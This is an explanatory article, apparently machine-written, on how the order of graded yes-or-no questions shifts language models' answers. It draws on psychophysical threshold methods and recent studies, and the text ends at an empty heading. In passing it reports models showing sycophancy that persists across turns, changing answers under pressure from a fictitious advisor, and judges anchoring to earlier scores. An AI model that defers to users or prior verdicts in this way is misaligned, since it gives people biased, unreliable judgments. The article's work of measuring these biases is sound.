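# Order effects when a language model is asked a series of escalating or de-escalating yes-or-no questions

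## Thresholds, ordered runs and the two classical errors

An order effect is a change in an answer caused by the order of the questions rather than their content. Psychologists know such effects from experiments on faint lights and sounds. Evaluators of language models encounter them when they vary a case by degrees to find where the model's answer changes.

An evaluator writes nine versions of a case in which a water company puts off a repair for a week to save money and, as a result, some of its customers fall ill for two days. The versions differ only in the number of people who fall ill: 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. Each is followed by the same question, "Is this acceptable? Yes or no." The versions form a ladder of nine levels. A model will probably answer yes at level 1 and no at level 9, and the evaluator wants to know where in between the answer changes. The easiest way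 to find out is to present the cases in one conversation, either from level 1 upward (an ascending run) or from level 9 downward (a descending run), but the two runs can give different results.

Research on models already uses ladders of this kind. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used four levels of severity (minor, moderate, major and critical) for each of three types of crime. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and the researchers checked them by hand. Levels that differ only in a word have an order but no measurable distance between them, so a change of answer between "moderate" and "major" can be located on the ladder but not measured. The water ladder uses numbers, with a roughly constant ratio between neighbouring levels.

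### The psychometric function and the threshold

A model that samples its answers can give a yes at level 5 in one conversation and a no in the next, even when both conversations contain exactly the same text. Something similar happens in people. According to the encyclopedia entry *Psychophysics*, an observer's sensitivity fluctuates irregularly, so that the same light triggers a response at one moment and none at another. Researchers therefore describe the change from one answer to the other with a curve, the psychometric function, which gives the probability of yes at each level. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) sets out a common form of it:

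p(x) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) · F(x; α, β)

Here x is the level and F is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets where F reaches its midpoint, and β sets how gradually it climbs. The lapse rate γ is the chance of a yes far below the midpoint, and the lapse rate κ is the chance of a no far above it. These two rates keep the probability of a yes away from 0 and 1 at the extremes.

The formula describes a ladder on which yes becomes more likely with each step up. On the water ladder yes becomes less likely, so 1 − F replaces F. If F is the logistic curve, α is 5.5, β is 0.5 and there are no lapses, the probability of yes is about 0.95 at level 4, 0.73 at level 5, 0.27 at level 6 and 0.05 at level 7.

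The threshold is the level at which yes and no are equally likely. In this example it is 5.5, between 20 and 50 people. It equals α only if the two lapse rates are equal, because at x = α the original formula gives ½ + (γ − κ)/2. Researchers also use "threshold" for the estimate that a procedure produces. This distinction matters because an order effect can change the estimate without changing the model's answers when each case is presented alone.

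Psychometric functions can be applied to models with little change. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed noise images to models that accept pictures and asked whether a pattern was present. They fitted a Weibull curve, P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β), to the share of yes answers at 160 levels of contrast from 0 to 0.8. The threshold was the contrast at which P reached 50%, or α(ln 2)^(1/β). They repeated the procedure with 25 wordings of the question and found the estimates highly sensitive to the wording. A threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, even before order is considered.

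### The method of limits

To estimate the whole curve, an experimenter can present every level many times in random order, which is the method of constant stimuli. The method of limits is a shortcut that locates only the places where the answers change. Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics, described both methods in *Elemente der Psychophysik* in 1860. Tan and Pizlo list the steps of the method of limits in *Classical Psychophysical Methods*, and on the water ladder they are as follows.

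1. Begin an ascending run at level 1, where the answer is hardly in doubt, and record the answer.
2. Go up one level at a time and record each answer.
3. Take the midpoint between the last yes and the first no as the threshold for that run. If the last yes comes at level 5 and the first no at level 6, the run gives 5.5.
4. Begin a descending run at level 9, go down one level at a time, and take the midpoint between the last no and the first yes.
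5. Repeat with equal numbers of runs in the two directions, alternating them or mixing them at random, and average all the midpoints.

Each run covers the whole ladder in the full version, but stops at the first change of answer in the truncated version, which Tan and Pizlo describe as much more common. Truncation saves time, but *Psychophysical Methodology* (1969) showed from probability alone that the stopping rule by itself pushes the descending threshold above the ascending one.

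Using the midpoint as the threshold is a convention. If a model gives the same answer to a level every time, its psychometric function is a step, and the data show only that the change lies somewhere between two neighbouring levels. On the water ladder, the gap between levels 5 and 6 is from 20 people to 50.

### Habituation and anticipation

Step 5 averages over the two directions because each can carry its own bias. The Acoustical Society of America defines the *error of habituation* as a tendency to continue a response to a rising or falling series "longer than is appropriate". It defines the *error of expectation*, an older name for the error of anticipation, as a tendency to change the response too early. Both definitions use the term "constant error", which means a bias with a consistent direction, so more runs of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without removing the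 bias.

The standard does not define "appropriate", and the term is hard to define for a human observer because earlier trials can influence every trial after the first. For a language model, a natural reference is its answer to each level in a fresh context, a new conversation containing only the instructions and one case. Habituation then means keeping an answer past the level at which it changes when each level is presented alone, and anticipation means changing the answer before that level.

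Suppose that in fresh contexts the model accepts the repair delay up to level 5 and rejects it from level 6 on, which gives a threshold of 5.5. If it keeps each answer one level too long in an ordered run, it says yes up to level 6 and no at level 7 in the ascending run, for a threshold of 6.5. In the descending run, it says no down to level 5 and yes at level 4, for a threshold of 4.5. Read literally, these answers put the largest acceptable number of victims at 50 in the ascending run and 10 in the descending run.

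The direction gap is the ascending threshold minus the descending threshold, which is +2 here. If the model had changed its answer one level too early in each run, the two thresholds would have been swapped and the gap would have been −2.

| Ladder | Error | Ascending threshold | Descending threshold | Direction gap | Yes answers over a full ascending run, compared with a descending one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
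| Yes likelier going up (is the light visible?) | Habituation | too high | too low | positive | fewer |
| Yes likelier going up | Anticipation | too low | too high | negative | more |
| Yes less likely going up (is the harm acceptable?) | Habituation | too high | too low | positive | more |
| Yes less likely going up | Anticipation | too low | too high | negative | fewer |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Changing the ladder from visibility to acceptability reverses the sign of the difference in yes counts. The gap in levels keeps its sign, because holding either answer too long makes the change come later in the run. In an ascending run, habituation prolongs the noes on a visibility ladder, so an observer looks less sensitive to light. On an acceptability ladder it prolongs the yeses, so a model looks more tolerant of harm. To identify the error from the share of yes answers in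 the two directions, instead of from the thresholds, an evaluator has to know whether answers change from no to yes or from yes to no as the level rises.

Let θ be the threshold in fresh contexts, and suppose the ascending run overshoots it by a levels and the descending run by d levels, where a negative value means the answer changes too early. The two thresholds are then θ + a and θ − d, so the gap between them is a + d and their average is θ + (a − d)/2. The average equals θ only if a = d, which means the answer changes equally late or equally early in both runs. A gap of zero does not rule out order effects, because habituation on the way up and an equal amount of anticipation on the way down would also produce it, and the average would then be off by a levels.

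### A worked example from human vision

*Psychophysical Methods*, a CUNY textbook chapter, gives a small set of answers from one participant, who reports whether a circle of light is visible. Brightness ranges from 1 to 50 units in steps of 7, and each run stops at the first change of answer.

| Run | Start | Last answer before the change | First answer after the change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
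| Ascending 1 | 1 | no at 22 | yes at 29 | 25.5 |
| Descending 1 | 50 | yes at 22 | no at 15 | 18.5 |
| Ascending 2 | 8 | no at 15 | yes at 22 | 18.5 |
| Descending 2 | 43 | yes at 15 | no at 8 | 11.5 |

The average threshold is 22 in the ascending runs and 15 in the descending runs, so the direction gap is +7 units, or one step of the ladder. The pooled threshold is 18.5. Yes becomes more likely as the light brightens, so a positive gap has the sign expected from habituation. CUNY describes higher thresholds in ascending runs as quite common and attributes them to the observer settling into a routine.

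Four runs alone are not enough to support that conclusion. The two ascending thresholds also differ by 7 units, as do the two descending ones, so the gap is no larger than the variation between runs in the same direction. Experimenters vary the starting points so that participants cannot guess from earlier runs when their answer should change. In this table, both descending runs contain five yeses and then a no, although one began at 50 and the other at 43. This may be a coincidence, but a participant who was counting trials would give the same answers.

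The gap does not always have this sign in people either. *The dependence of frequencies of seeing on procedural variables II*, on human vision, contains an argument for the opposite result. If whatever happens at the end of a series strengthens the answers just before it, then descending series, which end in noes, should make noes more frequent, and ascending series should do the same for yeses. The descending threshold would then be higher. An experimenter might record this negative gap as anticipation, although on this account the observer did not anticipate anything.

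### What a model has in place of a memory

A human observer remembers earlier trials, and the observer's body also changes during the experiment. Exposure to light quickly lowers the eye's sensitivity, and darkness gradually restores it. A descending run that starts with bright lights can therefore raise the threshold for a time, and an observer who stops seeing the light sooner as a result is reporting correctly. Tiredness and boredom also affect the observer over a long session.

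*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024) describes a language model as having two forms of memory. Its weights store what it learned in training, and its context is the text it can use when producing an answer. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same throughout a session while the context grows with every turn. An earlier prompt or answer can therefore affect a later answer only because the model processes it again as part of the context.

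Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that the interface is stateless by default, so an evaluator's program has to send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers. The evaluator then does not have to resend it, but the model still receives the earlier turns. Some of OpenAI's models can also receive stored reasoning from those turns, so a log of yeses and noes may be an incomplete record of what the model received at level 7.

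Fixed weights do not make the influence of context weak. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an equivalence for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Let C be the whole context, Y some part of it, such as the first six turns of a run, and x the piece of text that the model is processing. The output of a transformer block then satisfies

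T_W(C, x) = T_{W + ΔW}(C without Y, x)

where W is a matrix of weights in the block and ΔW is a correction of the simplest possible kind, a matrix of rank one. In other words, the block with the six turns in view computes exactly what a slightly different block would compute without them. No computer carries out this change of weights; the equivalence is purely mathematical. The correction also depends on x, so it differs from one piece of text to the next and leaves nothing behind when the turns are gone. If the earlier turns make no difference to what the block's attention layer passes on, the correction is zero.

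An evaluator can remove the effect of earlier turns on a model by deleting them, which is not possible with a person. An hour's pause between level 4 and level 5 changes nothing if the text is the same, and neither does the number of fresh contexts already run, so sensory adaptation and fatigue have no direct counterpart in a model. But deleting the transcript may not restore the starting state of some experimental systems. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) presents a method that updates some of a model's weights during use, Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, proposes a design that generates weights from the live session, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) has a model edit its own weights.

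When applied to a language model, "habituation" and "anticipation" describe patterns in the answers without identifying their cause. The names suggest a habit and an expectation, and Tan and Pizlo trace the human bias partly to the participant's full knowledge of which way the series is going. A model has roughly similar information, because the rising numbers are in its context. But if it answers yes at level 6 where it would have answered no in a fresh context, it might be continuing a string of five yeses regardless of what the sixth case contains, or it might be comparing 50 victims with the 20 it has just accepted. Both produce the same positive gap. Evaluators can separate them by writing the model's earlier answers themselves, which Anthropic tells developers they can do and which is impossible with human observers. The same sixth case can then follow five yeses in one conversation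 and five noes in another.

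## How earlier turns change a model's next yes or no

When an ascending run on the water ladder reaches level 6, the context already contains five milder cases, five yeses and a series of rising numbers. Any of these can change the answer to the sixth case. Some would produce habituation and others anticipation, so the direction gap measures only their net effect.

### Five routes from an earlier turn to a later answer

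*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value seen earlier. After seeing 20 victims at level 5, a model might give the 50 at level 6 less weight than it would if it saw level 6 alone. In a descending run, it might give them more weight after seeing 100 at level 7. An earlier verdict or score can also act as an anchor. In each case the new answer moves toward the old one, so anchoring predicts habituation.

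*Pattern-following*, which means continuing the string of yeses regardless of the new case, also predicts habituation.

*Consistency with the model's own verdict* depends on what the earlier answers meant and who gave them. A model that has accepted 20 victims may accept 50 because the cases are alike, which is habituation again, but logic does not require it to. Accepting 20 commits the model to accepting 10, and rejecting 100 commits it to rejecting 200, but neither commits it to an answer on 50. In an ordered run, strict consistency therefore does not constrain the answers until the first change. Only a looser tendency to treat similar cases alike can delay that change.

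*Comparison with earlier cases* changes the standard the model uses to judge the next case. A case with 50 victims may seem severe after cases with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, because it is the worst so far, and tolerable after cases with 500, 200 and 100, because it is the mildest. Both shifts would produce anticipation. But if the model compares each case only with the previous one, 50 victims may seem like a small step from 20, which would produce habituation.

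The last route is an *inference that a change is due*. The steady progression can suggest that the questions are leading up to a threshold where the evaluator expects the answer to change. This predicts anticipation, meaning that the model changes its answer too early, in both escalating and de-escalating sequences.

| Route | Error it predicts | Manipulation that would isolate it | Direct evidence in language models |
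|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Habituation | Show a number or score that has no bearing on the case, and vary its size | For earlier scores and labels, but not for the number alone |
| Pattern-following | Habituation | Put a string of yeses or noes to unrelated questions before the case | In other tasks, not on a ladder |
| Consistency with own verdict | Habituation | Hide the earlier answers, or attribute them to someone else | For a second answer to the same question |
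| Comparison with earlier cases | Anticipation if the whole set moves the standard, habituation if only the neighbouring case matters | Show the earlier cases without any answers | For ratings, not for yes-or-no verdicts |
| Inference that a change is due | Anticipation | Keep the cases and answers the same, but announce a short or a long series | None found |

### The effect of a single earlier answer

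Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how one earlier answer affects the next when everything else stays the same. The study covers four domains (activities, foods, animals and social groups), each with 30 entities and six yes-or-no questions. For chess, the questions include "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess dangerous?" Pairing the questions about each entity in both orders gives 30 pairs per entity, or 3,600 in total.

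Each conversation began with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model to answer in one word as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. Then came the first question, an answer to it, and the second question. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's turn, as Yes in one conversation and No in the other. The two conversations differed in only one token, the unit of text that a model processes, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that token.

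The measure is the log-odds of a yes to the second question, ℓ = log(P(yes)/P(no)). The coupling of a pair is the difference that the first answer makes:

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | first answer Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | first answer No)

If the probability of a second yes is 0.73 after a yes and 0.27 after a no, the log-odds are about +1 and −1, and the coupling is 2. A positive coupling means that a first yes makes a second yes more likely than a first no does.

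On a ladder, a coupling of κ would produce a direction gap. In the logistic curve from the first section, the log-odds of a yes at level x in a fresh context are (α − x)/β. Suppose the latest answer adds κ/2 to the log-odds if it was a yes and subtracts κ/2 if it was a no. The model then reaches even odds at α + βκ/2 on the way up and at α − βκ/2 on the way down, so the gap is βκ. With β = 0.5, a coupling of 2 would give a gap of one level, and a coupling of −2 would give a gap of −1, or anticipation. For the same coupling, the gap is smaller in size when the model's curve is steeper (a smaller β).

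Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models (models anyone can download and inspect) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In 21 of them, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second yes by 0.06 to 0.22 on average. In the other, the smallest Qwen3 model, the average change was 0.71, and a first yes made a second yes more likely in every case. But in 15 of the 19 models further trained to follow instructions, a first yes made a second yes less likely in most cases.

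Some negative couplings are reasonable, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has reason to deny that it is a vegetable. The negative majority is therefore no evidence of anticipation on a ladder, where the same question is repeated about similar cases. It does count against a simple tendency to repeat the previous yes or no, which would make every coupling positive.

#### One direction inside the model

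Inside a model, each token has a vector of numbers at every layer, which later layers and later tokens draw on. Armstrong subtracted the vector at the answer token when the answer was No from the vector when it was Yes. The result is a direction for each question:

d_q = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q)

Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, for entities not used to choose the layer. Questions at neighbouring levels of a ladder are nearly identical, so their directions are probably similar and their coupling relatively high. That would favour habituation, but Armstrong did not test graded cases.

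Averaging the directions over many questions gave one shared direction g for each model. Armstrong then removed it across a band of layers, by replacing each vector's component along g with m, its average value in ordinary text:

h ← h − ((h · g) − m) g

Removing a single direction left at most 17% of the coupling between an earlier answer and the next one in any model. Removing a random direction left 75% to 106% of it in the instruction-tuned models. Most of the effect of an earlier yes or no therefore passes through that one direction, whatever the topic.

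Removing this direction does not reliably recover the answers a model gives in a fresh context. Even with the least damaging version of the procedure, three of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept their original answers to only 60% to 78% of standalone questions. The direction seems to reflect both a model's last answer and part of its general tendency to say yes or no.

#### Why the sign varies

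To find out why the same trace raises one answer and lowers another, Armstrong added a step of fixed size along g and recorded how the second answer changed. The step made a yes more likely for some questions and less likely for others. The second question's response to the step predicted the pair's coupling in nearly all the models, while the strength of the trace left by the first question did not, so the sign of the coupling depends mainly on the second question.

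Training also changes how earlier turns affect the next answer. In three base models, before instruction tuning, 0%, 0% and 21% of questions showed a negative response. In their instruction-tuned versions, the shares were 14%, 49% and 43%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later model built on one of the same base models, the share was 96%.

In that model, changing the system prompt alone could reverse the effect. Under the survey prompt, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling, compared with 81% under a prompt that described a helpful assistant. This share moved by less than 20 percentage points in the five other models Armstrong compared in this way. An evaluator who has measured carryover in one model should measure it again after a change of version or system prompt, because even its direction may be different.

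A large coupling may not change many answers. In about two thirds of the test pairs for instruction-tuned models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when asked that question alone. If an earlier turn lowers the log-odds of that answer from 5 to 3, its probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.953. Near the threshold, the same shift could lower the probability of a yes from 0.73 to 0.27.

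### Repeating a word or standing by a verdict

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, formalises repetition with a single parameter. With probability r the second answer copies the first, and otherwise it follows the probabilities for the second question alone. Applied to a ladder, this gives

P(yes at x | previous yes) = r + (1 − r) · p(x)

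P(yes at x | previous no) = (1 − r) · p(x)

where p(x) is the psychometric function in fresh contexts. With the same curve as before and r = 0.3, even odds come at about level 5.96 after a yes and 5.04 after a no, a gap of 0.9 levels. If r is ½ or more, a yes remains at least as likely as a no all the way up the ladder, provided that the previous answer was a yes.

The formula fits both pattern-following and consistency because it does not specify why the answer recurs. Reversing the wording of the earlier questions would separate the two explanations. A model that finds the first five cases acceptable would answer no five times to "Is this unacceptable?" If the sixth question is then "Is this acceptable?", pattern-following favours a no and consistency favours a yes.

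When a model's answers are almost certain, it can be impossible to tell how earlier turns affect them. In Kang's pilot on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 question pairs, and the results fit more than one explanation.

The evidence for pattern-following comes from other tasks. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) describes models that had to read values from images in which one of several repeated elements differed from the rest. The models often noticed the difference but still gave the value that fitted the other elements. In one example, Sonnet-4.6 estimated that a card was about 118% as wide as its neighbours, correctly rounded this to 120%, and then settled on 100%. ChatGPT-5.3's rate of such errors fell from 93.2% to about 40% when it reasoned with intermediate effort. The pattern was in the image rather than in the model's earlier answers, so the result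 shows only that a model can notice a difference and still answer as if it were not there.

Model size may also matter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that placing one set of worked examples before multiple-choice questions made some models favour certain answer positions more strongly, but only slightly affected the largest models.

The evidence for consistency is more direct. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from a fictitious second model before asking for a final answer. The model's first choice was either still visible at that point or replaced with "xx". Averaged across types of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first choice was visible and in 32.5%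 when it was hidden. When the advice was neutral, containing no information, it never abandoned a visible choice.

Blindly copying the earlier answer could also produce these results, so Kumaran and colleagues tested for it with an easier task, asking the model which of two numbers was even. The model rejected the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials when they substituted it for the model's correct one, but departed from its own correct answer in only 8.8%. The content of the question therefore affected the final answer.

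*Who Flips?* (2026) isolates the effect of stated authorship. Seven models read an argument against their answer, either with no stated source or with a note that the model itself had produced it in an earlier session. The note raised the share of changed answers in all seven, by 7.1 percentage points on average. An evaluator could vary authorship in a run the same way, by presenting the five earlier verdicts once as the model's own and once as another respondent's. In both experiments, however, the model reconsidered a question it had already answered, whereas each turn of a run presents a new case.

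### Scores and labels from an earlier judgment

Developers often use language models as judges that score other models' output, and an earlier score may remain in the prompt when a revised text comes back. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether it affects the new score. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were answers to tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. There were three versions of the prompt:

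1. The task, the text and the scoring guide, with no history.
2. The same, with a note that the text was a revision.
3. The same, with the note, an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

The researchers ran each combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling. The table compares the third prompt with the first. Cohen's d is the difference between the two means in units of their standard deviation.

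| Judge | Change in mean score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

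The 95% interval for the change in score is below zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The last column matters most for yes-or-no questions, because a small shift in score can change many verdicts when scores are close to the threshold.

A second experiment used category labels, which are closer to a yes or no. People had labelled 441 messaging campaigns for compliance with rules. On 222 campaigns that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without history and 11.3% of the time when the prompt contained the earlier wrong label. Adding only a note about revision did not lower accuracy. On the other 219 campaigns, a wrong label in the prompt lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

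These results are evidence that an earlier judgment pulls a later one toward it, which on a ladder of questions would mean habituation. They are weaker evidence for anchoring in the strict sense, where the prior number itself shifts the new score and a prior score of 1.0 should therefore lower it more than 3.9 does. For one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 almost regardless of the prior score. But for one summarisation task, its mean score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point of prior score.

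There is also a more ordinary explanation for part of the effect. Every prior score was below the acceptance threshold, which implied that an earlier judge had rejected the text. A judge that treats that rejection as evidence has reason to be stricter. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that the third prompt also added an attempt number, and that isolating the score's effect would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number. For the water ladder, an evaluator could put a meaningless reference number, such as 20 or 100, before the case and check whether its size changes the verdict.

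### How a change of topic weakens carryover

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked at longer conversations, in which a model answered a series of questions in turn. They recorded whether each answer showed a certain behaviour: refusing, giving a false answer, or sycophancy, which means deferring to the user's opinion. For each of three open-weight models and six datasets, they generated 100 conversations and calculated how often one state followed another. Their measure of persistence is the sum of two probabilities:

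Tr(T) = P(present | present before) + P(absent | absent before)

The sum is 1 if the previous answer carries no information about the next. It averaged 1.31 when consecutive questions were on similar topics. It was highest for refusal, at 1.57 and 1.59 in the two datasets, and lowest for false answers, at 1.13 and 1.12. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the average fell to 1.06. The latest turn had the most influence, and the turns two and three back had smaller effects.

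The researchers also compared the models' average internal state when a behaviour was present with the average when it was absent. The two averages were further apart for more persistent behaviours, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the angle separating them and the sum. Shuffling the topics greatly reduced the persistence but hardly changed the angle, so the models still represented the presence and absence of a behaviour differently even when the previous answer had much less influence on the next.

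Sorting questions by topic raises the sum even without carryover, because similar questions tend to get similar answers even in separate conversations. This explains part of the fall from 1.31 to 1.06. The problem is severe on a ladder. If a model answers each level of the water ladder independently, with five yeses and then four noes, it stays at yes in four of the five transitions from yes and at no in all three transitions from no. The sum is then 1.8 without any carryover.

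Simhi and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions after different preceding states. The two probabilities they report for each dataset add up to between 1.03 and 1.20. These sums are smaller than most of the original figures, although they come from one model and a selected set of questions. They support a real but modest carryover effect.

Most of the persistence disappeared when the topic changed, which suggests that pattern-following, the tendency to continue a string of answers regardless of content, does not explain most of it. The levels of a ladder all belong to one topic, so carryover in a run may be stronger than in these shuffled conversations.

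### Earlier cases as a standard of comparison

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives evidence that a model judges magnitude differently when other cases are in its context. Models rated how happy or unhappy gains and losses of money would make them, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each prompt contained one outcome, the ratings followed a curve. When a prompt contained several outcomes, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, and the exponent of the fitted curve rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 is a straight line. The curves also straightened on average when the model's own earlier ratings were in context, but simulated participants based on the same model differed widely.

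A change of this kind could move a threshold without pulling the answer toward any earlier one. Suppose a model rates the badness of x victims as (x/500)^ρ, relative to the worst case on the ladder, and rejects anything above 0.25. The threshold is about 31 victims with an exponent of 0.5 and about 116 with an exponent of 0.95. If the exponent rose equally in both runs, both thresholds would rise, and the direction gap would be zero even though the average was too high.

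The model's standard could instead shift so far that it pushes the new verdict away from earlier ones, but less evidence supports this. *AMEL* (2026) uses the word "contrast" for items that contradict a one-sided history of verdicts, but explains that the model resists the history rather than overcorrecting against it. A direct test would list the five milder or the three more severe cases without verdicts, then ask only about level 6.

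### Whether a change seems due

There seems to be no direct test of the last route, although it is the closest analogue of human anticipation. If a model changes its answer too early in a run, the cause could be an expectation about the series, a shift in its standard for answering yes, or a tendency for each answer to make the same answer less likely next time.

The closest experiment is in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which tested random choice. Models were told to choose between two actions with given probabilities, ten times in a row, with their earlier choices in view. Five models achieved an even split by alternating. They switched actions between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas independent choices would switch about half the time. When the target for one action was one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about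 12 expected from random choice. The models' earlier choices evidently affected when they next switched.

The same record could also make models switch less. When the two probabilities were unequal, some models almost always chose the likelier action. Haiku, for example, chose the less likely one in only 5 of 960 decisions, where the instructions implied about 166. The instructions also gave the models a reason to keep track of their choices, which a question about whether a delayed repair is acceptable does not.

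An evaluator could test the route on the water ladder by keeping the first six cases and the five earlier "yes" answers the same, and labelling the sixth case either "case 6 of 9" or "case 6 of 40". If the model answers "no" more often with the first label, the announced length of the series has affected its answer. Repeating the test in descending order would show whether announcing a shorter series also makes the first "yes" come earlier, or makes a "no" more likely in both directions.

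## What experiments on repeated verdicts have found

Several studies have measured how a series of verdicts affects the next one, but none presented graded cases in ascending and then descending order. Their main results seem to disagree. One study reports that models follow earlier verdicts, while others report that models move away from them. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in how the studies defined their scores.

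### Histories of mostly yes or mostly no

The largest of these studies is *AMEL*, with 84,088 calls to 12 models. The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each task had seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad test items. A model judged each item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of several histories. A history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with answers that were 90% yes, 90% no or evenly split.

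The experimenter, not the model under test, supplied the answers in the histories, and those answers were correct. A history of noes about code therefore consisted mostly of bad code, so the earlier answers and the quality of the earlier items always changed together.

#### Which way the answers moved

The study's bias score compares the same item with and without a history:

B = P(r | history) − P(r | fresh context)

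Here r is "yes" for a history of mostly yeses and "no" for the other two kinds of history. After a one-sided history, a positive score means movement toward the majority answer and a negative score means movement away. The mean score was −0.054, or about five percentage points. *AMEL* describes this as a pull toward the history, but its definition implies the opposite.

The discrepancy is clearer in the results for each kind of history. The last column gives each score as a change in the probability of a yes.

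| History | Answer counted | Mean score | Change in yes, by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% no | no | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | no | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% yes | yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Under this definition, every kind of history made a yes more likely, and a history of noes had the largest effect. The overall mean of −0.054 combines changes in yes with changes in no, so it doesn't measure the change in either answer. When all three results are expressed as changes in the likelihood of a yes, they average about +9 points.

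The paper's definition and description still conflict, but two of its other results suggest that the definition is the better guide to the direction of the effect. First, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten fresh contexts but accepted them all ten times after ten turns of mostly noes. Each comment has a score of −1.00, as the definition requires. Second, a separate code review experiment measured the probability of a yes directly from the model's output. This probability started at 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and rose after both histories of yeses and histories of noes.

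The five comments also contradict the paper's explanation that its negative scores reflect only resistance to a one-sided history. Verdicts that change from unanimous rejection to unanimous acceptance have moved far away from the history.

Comparing the histories with one another removes any effect they share. Compared with an evenly split history, a history of mostly yeses made a yes 4.8 points less likely, and one of mostly noes made it 1.2 points more likely. This contrast effect was stronger for borderline items. The study's regression coefficients imply that a yes to those items became 20.7 points more likely after mostly noes, 16.1 after a split history and 3.9 after mostly yeses.

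It is less clear why yes became more likely after all three. GPT-4.1 Nano was very strict about code in fresh contexts, although only a third of the test items were clearly bad, and a series of correctly judged examples may have relaxed its standard. In a control experiment consistent with this idea, the model's probability of a no on the code items fell by 30 points after 50 evenly split judgments. After 50 factual questions and answers, it fell by only 5 points, which is within the range of chance. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 45 and 18 points. Most of the change therefore required earlier judgments, not just a longer conversation.

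#### How large the effect was

In the study, histories of noes changed the answers more than histories of yeses did. Ignoring direction, the average change was 0.169 after noes and 0.111 after yeses, a ratio of 1.52. The history reversed the majority answer in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and history.

Items on which a model was uncertain changed more. The mean score was −0.041 for items that received the same answer in every fresh context (d = −0.15) and −0.135 for the most uncertain items (d = −0.36). On a ladder, a model is most uncertain near the threshold, so carryover should be largest where the evaluator is trying to measure. The study also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the score, but chance inflates that figure. If a model says yes half the time, the share of yes answers in two sets of ten will differ by about 0.18 on average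 even when the history has no effect.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study's software could not classify 7% of the responses as yes or no. Often the model had answered that it depended. The reported d of −0.17 would be −0.03 if all of those responses had gone against the effect, and −0.32 if all had gone with it.

Scores after 5 and 50 turns of history were practically the same overall, and nearly the same within each kind of history. In the experiment that read probabilities directly, however, Llama's probability of a yes rose by a further 0.04 to 0.13 between 5 and 50 turns. More importantly for a short ladder, the study included no histories of one to four turns. In an ascending run on the water ladder, levels 2 to 5 come after one to four other cases, so the effect could still be building up over half the run.

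*AMEL* also concludes that the position of the earlier answers does not matter, but its test could not have detected an effect of position. In 50-turn conversations about code with two models, it placed five one-sided turns at the start, at the end or at intervals, and kept the other 45 evenly split. The mean scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. For the same models and task, 50 evenly split turns gave −0.30 and −0.45, which average −0.375, so the five one-sided turns had no measurable effect in any position.

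### A conversation that ran from clear yes to clear no

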